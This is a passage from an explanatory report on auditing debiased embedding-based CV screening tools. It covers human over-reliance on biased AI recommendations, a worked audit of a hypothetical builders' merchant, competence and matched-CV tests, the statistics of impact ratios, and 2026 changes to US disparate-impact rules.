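When the AI's recommendations were balanced or moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from them. Participants resisted slightly when the AI recommended only one group, but still followed its recommendations most of the time.

The study's design probably made participants more willing to follow the AI. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. They might have resisted more if the AI had passed over somebody who was clearly better. They also saw each kind of recommendation only once, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who uses the same tool for months has more chance to spot one, but only if somebody keeps track of whom the tool rejects.

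Most participants were not professional recruiters. In an exploratory analysis, hiring experience did not help predict their choices, but 39.2% of participants said they had little of it, so the result is weak evidence about people who screen CVs for a living.

### What made people less likely to follow the AI

Wilson and colleagues also asked participants to take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link two ideas, in this case race and social status. Participants who took it before choosing candidates appeared to make less stereotyped choices than those who took it afterwards. For high-paid jobs, for example, their preference for Black over White candidates was 13 percentage points higher.

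This is weak evidence that the test protects people from a biased AI. The interaction between task order and job status was significant, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant. The effect was also on people's choice of candidates in general, not specifically on how closely they followed the AI.

Doubting the AI did not reliably stop people from following it either. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates than when there was no AI.

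When a one-sided AI followed familiar stereotypes, recommending White men for high-paid jobs and non-White men for low-paid ones, participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average. When the AI did the opposite, their choices changed by 49.3 points. People may find it easier to resist a bias they expect. That would be a problem for a debiased tool, because any bias that remains may not follow the usual stereotypes.

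### Would the label "debiased" change anything?

The researchers did not assure participants in this experiment that the AI was fair. They said only that they wanted to know whether its recommendations resembled people's and made decisions more efficient. People can therefore follow a biased tool closely even when nobody has told them it was debiased. When the bias was moderate, participants' choices already matched the AI's so well that a reassuring label could hardly have increased the agreement.

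The label "debiased" could matter more where people would otherwise look for problems. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, which found that people relied less on recommendations biased towards German or Turkish candidates if they noticed the bias. The label might make people less likely to notice bias, or more likely to notice it by reminding them that such tools can be biased.

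To find out, researchers could show the same biased recommendations to two groups and tell only one group that the tool had been debiased or audited. They could then compare the groups' choices and how long each group spent reading the CVs. None of the studies described here made this comparison, so the evidence that debiasing claims reduce scrutiny is indirect. But the existing results show that an employer shouldn't rely on recruiters to catch bias that earlier tests missed.

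### When distrust leads back to human judgement

Warnings about debiased tools could do harm if employers respond by returning to unaided recruiters, who are also biased, as the callback experiments showed. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), a study of ChatGPT as a CV screener, cites a 2022 field study by Pisanelli in which a simple language model screened CVs. The gender gap in interview invitations was almost two-thirds smaller than when recruiters did the screening. An employer that rejected such a tool because it was not perfectly fair would have made the outcome less equal.

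In interviews by Surati and colleagues, several recruiters no longer trusted CVs that applicants had polished with AI, so they relied more on gut instinct and a sense of who would fit the company's culture. One admitted that her own bias affected all of the company's hiring. However, these recruiters had lost trust in the applications, not in the screening tools, so we can't assume they would react the same way to evidence that a tool was flawed.

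Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues showed no significant racial preference when they worked without AI. But they were choosing between equally qualified, invented candidates for a research study, with no boss, colleagues or company culture to consider. Their choices are much weaker evidence about real recruiters than experiments in which employers respond to applications without knowing they are being tested.

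Even employers who distrust vendors' claims have reason to consider debiasing methods. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that a US court might count debiasing as a less harmful alternative that the employer should have used, if it reduces a tool's disparate impact cheaply and with little loss of accuracy.

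## What should an audit of one particular use examine?

The same debiased embedding can produce fair shortlists for one job and unfair ones for another, so an audit has to examine a particular employer's use of it. Besides testing the embedding, the auditor needs to compare the shortlists with and without debiasing, check whether the tool can identify suitable applicants, and follow applications from the uploaded file to the interview.

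Published guidance outlines what an audit should examine. *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists bias audits, performance testing, and risk and impact assessments, and advises employers to repeat many of these steps from procurement to live use. FINDHR, an EU-funded project on discrimination by hiring software, has produced an auditing framework and a protocol for monitoring tools in use (AlgorithmWatch, *Project “FINDHR”*, 2022). Most of the specific tests below are inferred from experiments, and the table at the end separates them from the guidance.

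A hypothetical British builders' merchant hires 40 accounts assistants a year, and each vacancy attracts about 100 applications. The company's software embeds the CVs, uses linear erasure to remove information about sex, and ranks them by cosine similarity to the job advertisement. A recruiter sees the top ten and passes four to the branch manager for interview.

### Describing the use

The auditor first records which embedding model the software uses, how the vendor debiased it, and what the job advertisements say. The audit should use the merchant's own applications, in this case last year's 4,000. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a difference in outcomes may depend on whether the applicants are recent graduates seeking sales jobs in Michigan or people who left school early and want warehouse work in New York. If the merchant opened a branch in France, gendered job titles in French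 CVs would give the software a clue to an applicant's sex that English CVs mostly lack.

The auditor should apply the cut-off separately to each vacancy instead of ranking all 4,000 people in one list. A "top ten" cut-off selects 25% of applicants when 40 people apply, 10% when 100 apply and 5% when 200 apply.

The vendor tried to remove only sex from the embeddings, but the merchant must not discriminate by age, disability or ethnicity either. Dates of education can reveal age, and a long absence from work can reflect illness. The audit should cover these attributes and combinations of them, such as women over 50 or Black men, because an average over a larger group can hide a problem in a smaller one. FINDHR's researchers spoke to job seekers in seven European countries, and some said they played down their experience so that software wouldn't filter them out as "too old". These accounts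 don't prove that any software did so, but they are a reason to test for it.

Disabled applicants may also need a different way to apply, because correcting an embedding cannot help someone who is unable to use the application form. Freeths' *Government Publishes Guidance on Responsible AI in Recruitment Processes*, a law firm's summary of the UK guidance, lists planning "reasonable adjustments" among the steps to take before deployment. These are changes that stop a process from putting disabled people at a disadvantage.

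Most of the tests require data on applicants' protected attributes, which employers may not hold. WIDE+'s *Just Hiring, a New Toolkit to Counter Discrimination in AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) describes how European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity or disability that auditors need to detect bias. One proposal in FINDHR's toolkit is secure multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.

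Suppose three employers have shortlisted 4, 7 and 2 disabled applicants and want to find the total without revealing their own counts to each other. Each splits its count into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each employer then adds up the three parts it holds and publishes the sum. The published sums add up to 13. More complex versions of this method could calculate selection rates when one organisation holds the scores and another holds the applicants' ethnicity.

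### What the embedding still reveals

The auditor can now train probes to predict sex from the debiased embeddings. The CVs should be real ones that the vendor did not use to fit the erasure. The auditor needs several types of nonlinear probe as well as a linear one, because one can fail where another succeeds. Training the same probes on the original embeddings provides a baseline. If the best probe was right 90% of the time before debiasing and 75% afterwards, the vendor has removed some but not all of the information about sex. The auditor should repeat the tests for age, ethnicity and disability.

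The merchant's applicants are applying for the same job from different occupations: some are bookkeepers, some work in shops and some run the office on a building site. The audit should also run probes within each of these groups, since erasure across a whole dataset can leave or even create differences within an occupation. The top ten may consist mostly of bookkeepers, so what probes can recover from bookkeepers' embeddings matters most.

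A probe can recover sex from the embeddings even when sex doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose every woman's CV has the embedding (2, 2, 1) and every man's has (2, 2, −1). A probe can identify everybody's sex from the third number. If the advertisement's embedding is (1, 0, 0), every CV gets a cosine score of 2/3, or 0.67, so sex doesn't affect the ranking. But if the merchant rewrites the advertisement and its embedding becomes (1, 0, 1), women score 3 / (3 × 1.41) = 0.71 and men score 1 / (3 × 1.41) = 0.24, so every woman ranks above every man even though the CV embeddings haven't changed.

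A successful probe is therefore a reason to test the decisions closely, with every advertisement the employer uses. These tests are still worth running if the probe fails, because another probe might succeed, and the keyword search or the recruiter may still respond to the attribute.

### Four versions of the same ranking

The most direct way to find out what debiasing achieves is to rank the same applicants several times, changing only the embedding. The auditor needs the original embedding, the debiased one, the original with random directions removed, and an embedding of redacted text.

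The version with random directions removed is a control. Almost any damage to an embedding makes a ranking more random, and a random ranking tends to select groups at equal rates. If random damage narrows the gap between women and men as much as debiasing does, the improvement has little to do with removing information about sex. Shao and colleagues, whose Stack Exchange work is discussed earlier, used such a control. For a fair comparison, the random version should change the embeddings about as much as debiasing does, which may mean removing many random directions to match the effect of removing one well-chosen direction. The auditor should also repeat the control with different random directions.

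The merchant might find that the pool contains 2,400 women and 1,600 men, that a quarter of each group is suitable, and that each version shortlists 400 people.

| Version | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Suitable women shortlisted | Suitable men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.5% | 12.3% | 0.69 | 120 of 600 (20%) | 112 of 400 (28%) |
| Random directions removed | 8.6% | 12.1% | 0.71 | 114 of 600 (19%) | 108 of 400 (27%) |
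| Debiased | 9.5% | 10.8% | 0.88 | 108 of 600 (18%) | 76 of 400 (19%) |
| Redacted text | 9.3% | 11.1% | 0.83 | 132 of 600 (22%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

Debiasing gives the best impact ratio and cuts the true positive rate gap from eight percentage points to one. The random control hardly changes either figure, so the improvement comes from removing information related to sex. But the debiased version shortlists fewer suitable women than the original, even though it shortlists more women overall. Redaction leaves a slightly larger gap than debiasing, but it shortlists 12 more suitable women than the original without reducing the total number of suitable applicants shortlisted. On these figures, the merchant would do better to redact the CVs than to debias the embedding.

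The audit should also test redaction and debiasing together on the embedding model the employer will use, because their combined effect depends on the model. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys added adversarial learning to redaction and measured the balance between women and men in the top 100 as a ratio. With the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the ratio improved from 0.67 to 0.89. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it fell from 0.92 to 0.67, which made the top 100 less equal.

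Comparing ranks and selections is safer than comparing average similarity scores. *Auditing and Mitigating Demographic Bias in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems* (Dutta, 2026) measured how a suspect's stated race affected searches of invented police reports. Of the six embedding models tested, text-embedding-ada-002 had the smallest average change in similarity, 0.0043, but its results moved the furthest, by an average of 7.44 places. With text-embedding-3-small, scores changed by 0.0063 but results moved only 1.82 places. This is probably because text-embedding-ada-002 gives many documents almost the same score, so a tiny change moves a document past several others. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim the smallest score bias for a model that has the least stable ranking.

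This comparison should also use applicants whose data the vendor has not seen. If a vendor keeps adjusting a model until it passes the four-fifths rule on one set of applicants, that result is weak evidence that the model would pass on another set.

### Changing one thing on a CV

Comparing real applicants shows whether groups get different results, but not always why. Matched CVs can help find the cause. The auditor takes a real CV, changes one feature, embeds it again and puts it back among the other 99 applications for that vacancy. The auditor then records the change in score and whether the CV moves into or out of the top ten. Changing one CV at a time can detect a penalty applied equally to everyone, which ManpowerGroup's ranking test could not.

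The audit needs several lists of names for each group, including lists of equally common names, because name frequency has reversed results before. Gaebler and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter records, trained a model to estimate how strongly each one signalled race and gender, and used the 20 strongest first-and-last-name pairs for each group. Strong signals make an effect easier to detect, but the merchant should also include names that its own applicants have. The rest of the CV must fit the new identity too. Gaebler and colleagues removed the locations of jobs applicants had held as students, because these could contradict the new college.

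The auditor then varies other signals separately:

- Pronouns and titles, where they appear in a profile or a quoted reference.
- Colleges of similar standing that differ in the sex or ethnicity of their students.
- Clubs, such as a women's and a men's football team at the same level.
- Career gaps, with the total experience and the most recent job unchanged.
- Length, by adding or cutting text that has no bearing on the job.
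- Wording, such as "organised" instead of "led" for the same task, or the same CV rewritten by different AI models.

Some of these features could matter for some jobs, so a change in rank isn't always discrimination. If an 18-month gap in a CV lowers an applicant for an accounts assistant job by 20 places, the merchant has to explain what the gap indicates about the person's bookkeeping.

Adding a club or voluntary role to a CV also adds text, and extra text can help a candidate whatever its content. Chen and Xiao had language models choose between a CV with a section on community work and interests and the same CV without it. The models chose the CV with the extra section 64.8% of the time when its content was neutral and 58.8% to 63.4% when it signalled a particular ethnic background. An audit should therefore compare a CV that lists a club with one that has neutral text of similar length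 in its place, rather than with one that has no such text.

The same experiment shows how a test can make models appear biased when they aren't. When the models had to pick a winner between minority and Anglo candidates, the impact ratio was 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so in at least 94% of cases, and the disparity disappeared. Many of the forced choices had gone to whichever CV came first. An embedding tool scores each CV separately, so presentation order can't affect the scores. But a ranked list still forces choices between near-equal scores, so the auditor should check whether small differences consistently disadvantage the same group or cancel out.

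An audit should also use signals that range from strong to faint, because only faint ones revealed differences between the models in Chen and Xiao's study. An auditor who used only strong signals might wrongly conclude that two products were equally sensitive.

All these tests should use the merchant's real advertisements and cut-off, because adding details about the employer and applying a stricter standard have both exposed gaps that simpler tests missed. FINDHR's artificial CVs, which its researchers based on anonymised CVs from 1,100 donors, may be useful extra material.

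### When equal treatment means nothing

A tool that can't judge CVs may still treat all groups alike. A lottery, for example, gives women and men the same chance but doesn't help the employer choose. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025), a July 2025 audit, tested free versions of eight AI chatbots for both bias and competence. It found that one looked fair largely because it didn't distinguish strong CVs from weak ones.

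Webster wrote three invented CVs, one each for a director of finance, a human resources (HR) manager and a head of fraud prevention. Three experienced recruiters confirmed that the finance candidate was a strong match for the intended job, the HR candidate a moderate one and the fraud candidate a weak one. The chatbots then scored the CVs from 1 to 100 under 18 names and with the name removed. For the finance and HR CVs, Grok 3's average score was the same for every combination of race and sex as it was without a name, so an audit that used only those two CVs would have found no sign of bias.

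The next experiment scored each CV against the other two jobs as well as its own. For the HR job, GPT-4o gave the HR manager 83, the fraud candidate 61 and the finance manager 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. Across all three jobs, whether the CV matched the job explained none of the variation in Grok 3's scores.

Webster then wrote two CVs describing service-industry workers with no financial experience and submitted them for the finance job. One was well written. The other used financial terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok 3 gave the well-written CV 15 and the absurd one 92. Mistral's Magistral model gave them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o gave both low scores and described the absurd one as satirical or incoherent.

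Grok 3 could reject some unsuitable people, but it seems to have relied heavily on vocabulary. It gave different names equal scores, but that was little help to an applicant who had the right experience and lost out to somebody whose CV had the right words. These were free chatbots that newer models have replaced, and Webster used very few CVs, so the scores don't show how a current embedding tool would perform. But the two experiments are cheap enough for any employer to repeat.

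They may be especially useful for embeddings, because cosine similarity measures how close a CV is to the advertisement in meaning, not whether the applicant did the work. The merchant could score a site manager's CV against the accounts job, then add "ledger", "VAT" and "reconciliation" in sentences that claim no experience, and score it again. If the site manager reaches the top ten, equal selection rates don't justify trusting the tool.

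Passing such tests shows only basic competence, since the merchant rarely has to choose between a bookkeeper and a site manager. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a harder test in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They split each job description into required and preferred qualifications and used a language model to write a CV with exactly the required ones. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three of these, and stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications. Employers may disagree about other comparisons, but a candidate who has all of another's qualifications and at least one more relevant one should rank higher.

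Nine language models compared the CVs in each of these pairs and could decline to choose. The table covers four of the models and gives the share of pairs in which each picked the stronger CV. The two figures in each cell are for CVs written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 97%, 99% | 99%, 99% |
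| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 93%, 98% | 98%, 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50%, 59% | 74%, 90% | 86%, 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64%, 67% | 74%, 77% | 73%, 81% |

Most models made far more mistakes by declining to choose than by picking the weaker candidate. On real CVs, the share of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points. Castleman and colleagues therefore regard a good result as necessary but not sufficient.

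The method needs a small change for an embedding tool, because the tool scores every CV and has no option to abstain. The auditor can count how often the stronger CV gets the higher score, which would be 50% of the time by guessing. Castleman and colleagues also reworded CVs without changing the qualifications, and the auditor can compare the effect of rewording with the effect of removing a required qualification. If rewording changes the score more, the ranking depends more on phrasing than on qualifications.

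The auditor should run these pairs separately on CVs from women and men, older and younger people, and people with and without career gaps. A tool that detects the missing qualification in 95% of men's pairs but only 70% of women's is more accurate for men. Psychologists call this differential validity, and Raghavan and colleagues argue that it should be a top concern.

### Who counts as suitable?

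In constructed pairs, one candidate is better by definition, so the auditor doesn't have to judge who is suitable. Real applicants require that judgement, and Raghavan and colleagues doubt that anyone can define an objective measure of a good employee. US guidelines accept three kinds of evidence that a selection method is valid: its scores predict results at work, it resembles the work itself, or it measures a characteristic that the job requires.

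Results at work seem the best measure for checking the tool, but the merchant has them for only 40 people a year, all of whom passed the screening. Managers' appraisals can also be biased. A record such as errors in the accounts after six months would be harder to distort, though it may depend on how busy the branch is. Past hiring decisions are a poor substitute, because a tool can match them by copying the recruiters' prejudices.

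A work sample is probably the merchant's best option. The merchant could ask applicants to reconcile a set of invoices and have somebody mark the answers without seeing names or CVs. It must also give the exercise to a random sample of the applicants the tool rejected. Otherwise it will learn how well the shortlisted applicants perform, but not whether the tool rejected people who could do the work. It should also check whether disabled applicants need more time or a different format.

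Trained raters are cheaper, and they can judge redacted CVs against written criteria without knowing the tool's scores. The auditor can include matched CVs to check whether the raters themselves mark people down for career gaps or women's clubs, since biased ratings can make a biased tool look fair. Webster cites research on age discrimination in which classifiers looked unbiased until the researchers corrected the labels in the test data and found a disparity of ten percentage points.

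The raters need to assess only some of the 4,000 applicants. Suppose the four versions of the ranking shortlist 900 different people between them. The raters can assess those 900 and a random 300 of the remaining 3,100. If they judge 380 of the 900 and 60 of the 300 suitable, then about 20% of the remaining 3,100, or 620 people, are suitable. The whole pool therefore has about 1,000 suitable people, and the auditor can use the same ratings to estimate each version's true positive rates.

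The most basic assumption behind the merchant's tool is that the more a CV resembles the advertisement, the better the bookkeeper. *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2021) sets out audit questions for uncovering such assumptions in hiring systems. The merchant can test this one by checking whether people with higher similarity scores do better on the work sample. If they don't, removing sex from the embedding won't make the tool worth using.

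### Before and after the ranking

An embedding can represent only the text that the software extracts from a CV. The auditor should submit the same CV as a PDF, a Word file, a scan and a two-column document, then compare the extracted text and the final rank. Webster cites an audit by Rhea and colleagues of Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial tools that predict personality. The audit found that the tools' results changed substantially with irrelevant details such as the file format. If older applicants more often send scans and the software drops lines from them, the tool will disadvantage older people however well the vendor has debiased the embedding.

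The merchant should also record how many people from each group pass every later step, because modest differences multiply. Suppose women pass a distance rule at 0.94 of men's rate, the embedding ranking at 0.88 and the recruiter's review at 0.92. Each step satisfies the four-fifths rule on its own, but the whole process does not, because women pass it at only 0.94 × 0.88 × 0.92 = 0.76 of men's rate. Tests of separate modules would miss this, and FINDHR's *Just Hiring! How to counter discrimination in AI-powered software for recruitment* advises developers not to rely on such tests alone.

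The audit should test the recruiter's choices separately. Raghavan and colleagues warn that a low rank can prejudice later decision-makers against a candidate. For some vacancies, the merchant could show the top ten in random order and check whether the recruiter still favours the tool's highest-ranked candidates. It could also add two CVs from below the cut-off without marking them. If the recruiter picks these as often as the others, the ranking adds little.

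An audit can't rely on asking recruiters whether the tool seems biased. In one experiment that Webster cites, about 60% of participants failed to recognise a biased hiring algorithm even when the researchers prompted them to look for bias. FINDHR's toolkit recommends showing recruiters less personal information at first and revealing it later. The auditor can test the effect of this by comparing shortlists made with and without names.

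### What to repeat, and when

The merchant should repeat the whole audit if the embedding model changes. The vendor used the old model's embeddings to calculate which directions to erase, and those directions have no particular meaning in the new model. A new job or advertisement changes what the tool compares CVs with, so the merchant should repeat the selection-rate comparisons, matched-CV tests and competence tests. If the applicants change, for instance because the merchant starts advertising at a college, the selection rates and probe results may change even with the same software.

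Matched tests take a lot of work to prepare by hand. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), the ManpowerGroup study described earlier, uses language models to generate the CVs, so that developers can run the test each time they retrain the matching model. But generated CVs can contain mistakes that go unnoticed unless someone checks them. Castleman and colleagues checked 80 of their generated pairs by hand and removed four that contained minor errors.

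In the table below, "guidance" marks items that appear in New York City's rules, the UK guidance or FINDHR's recommendations. "Inferred" marks items that follow from the experiments in this and earlier sections; regulators may not require them.

| Question | Test | Data needed | What a bad result means | What a good result does not show | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the embedding still reveal a protected attribute? | Linear and nonlinear probes, overall and within each occupation | Real CVs that the vendor did not use, with applicants' attributes | Later steps could use the attribute | That no other probe could find it, or that decisions are fair | Inferred |
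| Do groups have different chances of selection? | Selection rates at the real cut-off, including combinations of groups | A full applicant pool with attributes and results | Some groups pass less often, for reasons the auditor must investigate | That the tool selects the right people in each group | Guidance for sex, ethnicity and their combinations; inferred for the real cut-off |
| Does debiasing help? | The same pool with original, debiased, randomly altered and redacted versions | Access to the embeddings, and independent ratings | Debiasing does nothing useful, or its cost is too high | That it will help with another job or model | Inferred |
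| Does a signal of group membership change the result? | Matched CVs that differ in one feature | Real CVs and advertisements, and several name lists | The tool treats similar applicants differently | That signals outside the test have no effect | Inferred |
| Can the tool judge CVs? | Mismatched and keyword-stuffed CVs, and pairs with a known better candidate | Advertisements and constructed CVs | Equal selection rates are no reason to use the tool | That it can separate close candidates in real life | Guidance for accuracy and performance testing; inferred for these tests |
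| Does it judge every group equally well? | True positive rates, and the same pairs for each group | Work samples or ratings, including some rejected applicants | The tool overlooks more good people in one group | That the ratings are free of bias | Inferred |
| Do other steps add bias? | Several file formats, pass rates at each step, and shortlists in random order | Original files and records of every decision | More debiasing of the embedding won't solve the problem | That recruiters will behave the same way when nobody is watching | Guidance to test beyond single modules; inferred for these tests |
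| Do the results still hold? | Repeat after a change of model, job or applicants, and at intervals | Version numbers, dates and earlier results | The previous audit no longer describes the tool | That the next change will be harmless | Guidance for repeated testing; inferred for which tests to repeat |

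## How should the numbers in an audit be read?

An impact ratio of 0.64 can mean that a tool is turning away women on a large scale, or only that one place on a shortlist of ten went to a man instead of a woman by chance. An auditor therefore needs the number of applicants as well as the ratio. The result can also depend on what the auditor chooses to count, so the auditor should decide this before seeing the data.

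### The four-fifths rule and whether it still applies

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted jointly with other federal agencies. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact, if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above.

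Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruitment programme attracted an unusual set of applicants. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not employers' duties on age or disability. Raghavan and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about whether and how to apply the rule through statistical tests.

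The rule was probably still in force at the start of December 2026, but it may not last much longer. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, described the guidelines as still in effect but unconstitutional. It argues that they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so push them towards decisions based on race. In July, the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines, which would apply until it did. The proposal later went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree gives the EEOC's projected dates as November 2026 for final action and January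 2027 for the change to take effect. The Labor Department has already withdrawn its own version for federal contractors, effective 26 October, through OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*.

Disparate impact remains part of Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, which only Congress can amend. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion doesn't end private lawsuits or claims under state law. New York City still requires impact ratios, and the 0.8 rule never bound a British employer such as the builders' merchant. An auditor can keep using 0.8 as a rough signal, as long as nobody treats it as a legal verdict.

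### The same ratio with 100 applicants and with 1,000

Suppose 30 of 400 women and 70 of 600 men pass a screening tool. The usual test divides the gap between their selection rates by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p_m − p_w) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_w + 1/n_m)]

Here p_m and p_w are the selection rates for men and women, n_m and n_w are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 10%. This gives z = 0.0417 / 0.0194 = 2.15. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise about 3% of the time. This probability is called the p-value. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, which means a z above 1.96 or below −1.96.

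The table compares this case with a smaller one and a much larger one. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data.

| Women passed | Men passed | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 7 of 60 (11.7%) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.18 to 2.34 |
| 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 70 of 600 (11.7%) | 0.64 | 2.15 | 0.43 to 0.97 |
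| 3,760 of 40,000 (9.4%) | 6,240 of 60,000 (10.4%) | 0.90 | 5.16 | 0.87 to 0.94 |

With 100 applicants, we can learn almost nothing from the ratio of 0.64. If one more woman and one fewer man had passed, both rates would have been exactly 10%. The z formula is only approximate with counts this small. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, gives a p-value of 0.74.

The largest case passes the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million times. At equal rates, 4,000 women would have passed, 240 more than did. The z score doesn't show whether a one-point gap matters in practice, so an auditor should report the ratio, its interval and the number of people affected, though none of these figures identifies the cause of the gap.

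### How many applicants an audit needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two groups of equal size, the number of applicants needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the gap to be detected and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. For a two-point gap around a selection rate of 10%, this is 2 × 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 3,500 people per group. Halving the gap to one point would quadruple the number.

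The builders' merchant has records for 2,400 women and 1,600 men, enough to detect a gap in selection rates of about 2.7 percentage points. In a single vacancy with 60 women and 40 men, the gap would have to be about 17 points to be detected, which is larger than the average selection rate.

The merchant should read its comparison of embeddings with these limits in mind. The original embedding passed 204 women and 196 men, a clear gap with a z of 3.87. The debiased one passed 228 women and 172 men, for an impact ratio of 0.88 and a z of 1.29. The remaining gap is not significant, but this doesn't show that debiasing removed it. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.73 to 1.07, so the screening might still fail the four-fifths rule or might slightly favor women.

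Disadvantages are even harder to detect in combined groups. Suppose 80 of the 4,000 applicants are Black women over 50, and four of them pass. Their selection rate is 5%, half that of everyone else, but the p-value is about 0.13. The merchant would need about 240 such applicants, or three years of records, for an 80% chance of detecting a disadvantage of that size, so finding no significant difference in a group of 80 is not reassuring.

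A small employer can combine several years of records if the tool and the jobs haven't changed much. The EEOC guidelines also allow evidence from other places that use the same procedure in the same way and in similar circumstances. Matched CVs can also help because the auditor can make as many as the test requires, but they can't replace a comparison of real applicants.

### Matched CVs need a different test

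The ordinary z formula assumes that the women and men are separate people, so it doesn't account for the pairing in matched CVs.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 CVs, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Both versions pass in 90 cases and neither passes in 884. Only the man's version passes in 20 cases, and only the woman's in six. In total, 110 of the men's versions pass and 96 of the women's. If the auditor treats the 2,000 versions as separate applicants, z is 1.03 and the difference looks like chance.

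McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used on their pairs of candidates, considers only the 26 pairs in which the name changed the result. If the tool had no preference, about half of those should favour each name. With b pairs favouring men and c favouring women, the test calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (14 − 1)² / 26 = 6.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this result is fairly strong evidence that the tool favours men's names. The other 974 pairs show that the name rarely changes the outcome, but they are not evidence of which names the tool favours.

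An auditor can use McNemar's test to compare two embeddings, because the same applicants appear in both rankings and the auditor can count those who pass under only one. The test can't compare real women with real men, because no woman has an otherwise identical male counterpart.

The pairs also need to be independent. If the auditor makes 25 pairs from each of 40 CVs, one CV right at the cut-off could produce most of the changed results. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem because they used each job advertisement for four pairs. They drew 2,000 random samples of advertisements, keeping each advertisement's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap for each sample. The spread of those gaps showed how uncertain the original estimate was. An auditor can resample CVs in the same way, keeping all the pairs from each CV together.

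### Which cut-off, and which step?

Earlier examples showed that two groups can have equal selection rates at one cut-off and very unequal ones at another. A high pass rate can also make a large disadvantage look small. If a tool passes 95% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.95, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but women are twice as likely to be rejected. A tool that passes at least 80% of every group can't fail the rule. For a filter that removes only a few applicants, the auditor should therefore report rejection rates too.

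The result also depends on whether the auditor examines the tool or the whole hiring process. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" policy, the agencies don't usually examine each step if the whole process has no adverse impact. An embedding that disadvantages women could therefore go unexamined if recruiters later favour them. However, the Office of Legal Counsel says that a claimant in a lawsuit must show which specific practice caused the disparity. An audit of a debiased embedding needs the ratio for the ranking step, because the final ratio can't show what the embedding did.

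### When pooled records reverse the result

Small numbers tempt auditors to pool jobs or employers, and New York's rules allow employers to combine their records. But if the groups apply to different places, pooling can reverse the result, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose two employers use the same tool with different cut-offs:

| Employer | Women passed | Men passed | Women's rate divided by men's |
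|---|---|---|---|
| A, which passes few people | 14 of 200 (7%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 0.70 |
| B, which passes many | 280 of 800 (35%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 294 of 1,000 (29.4%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 1.63 |

Women do worse than men at both employers, but men appear to be at a disadvantage in the pooled figures because most of the women applied to employer B, where everyone had a better chance. With different numbers, pooling could also make a tool that favours women in every job appear to favour men.

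The solution is to compare women with men at each employer, or for each vacancy, then average the comparisons. The Mantel-Haenszel method does this with weights based on the number of applicants, and here it gives 0.70.

Splitting the data can also hide discrimination if the auditor splits it by something the tool scores. In the earlier career-gap example, the tool passed half of the applicants without a gap, for both men and women, and nobody with one. An auditor who compared only men and women with the same gap status would find no disparity, even though the whole disparity came from how the tool treated gaps. Splitting by vacancy usually makes sense, because applicants choose the vacancy before the tool scores them.

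### Applicants whose group is unknown

US employers may soon have less information about applicants' race and sex. The EEOC has separately proposed ending the guidelines' record-keeping duties. Seyfarth notes that these duties, and federal workforce reports that the EEOC also wants to abolish, have been employers' legal basis for collecting such data. Since 21 September 2026, federal contractors have not had to invite applicants to disclose a disability, according to Williams Mullen's *OFCCP Issues Final Rule Removing Disability Tracking and Utilization Goals*.

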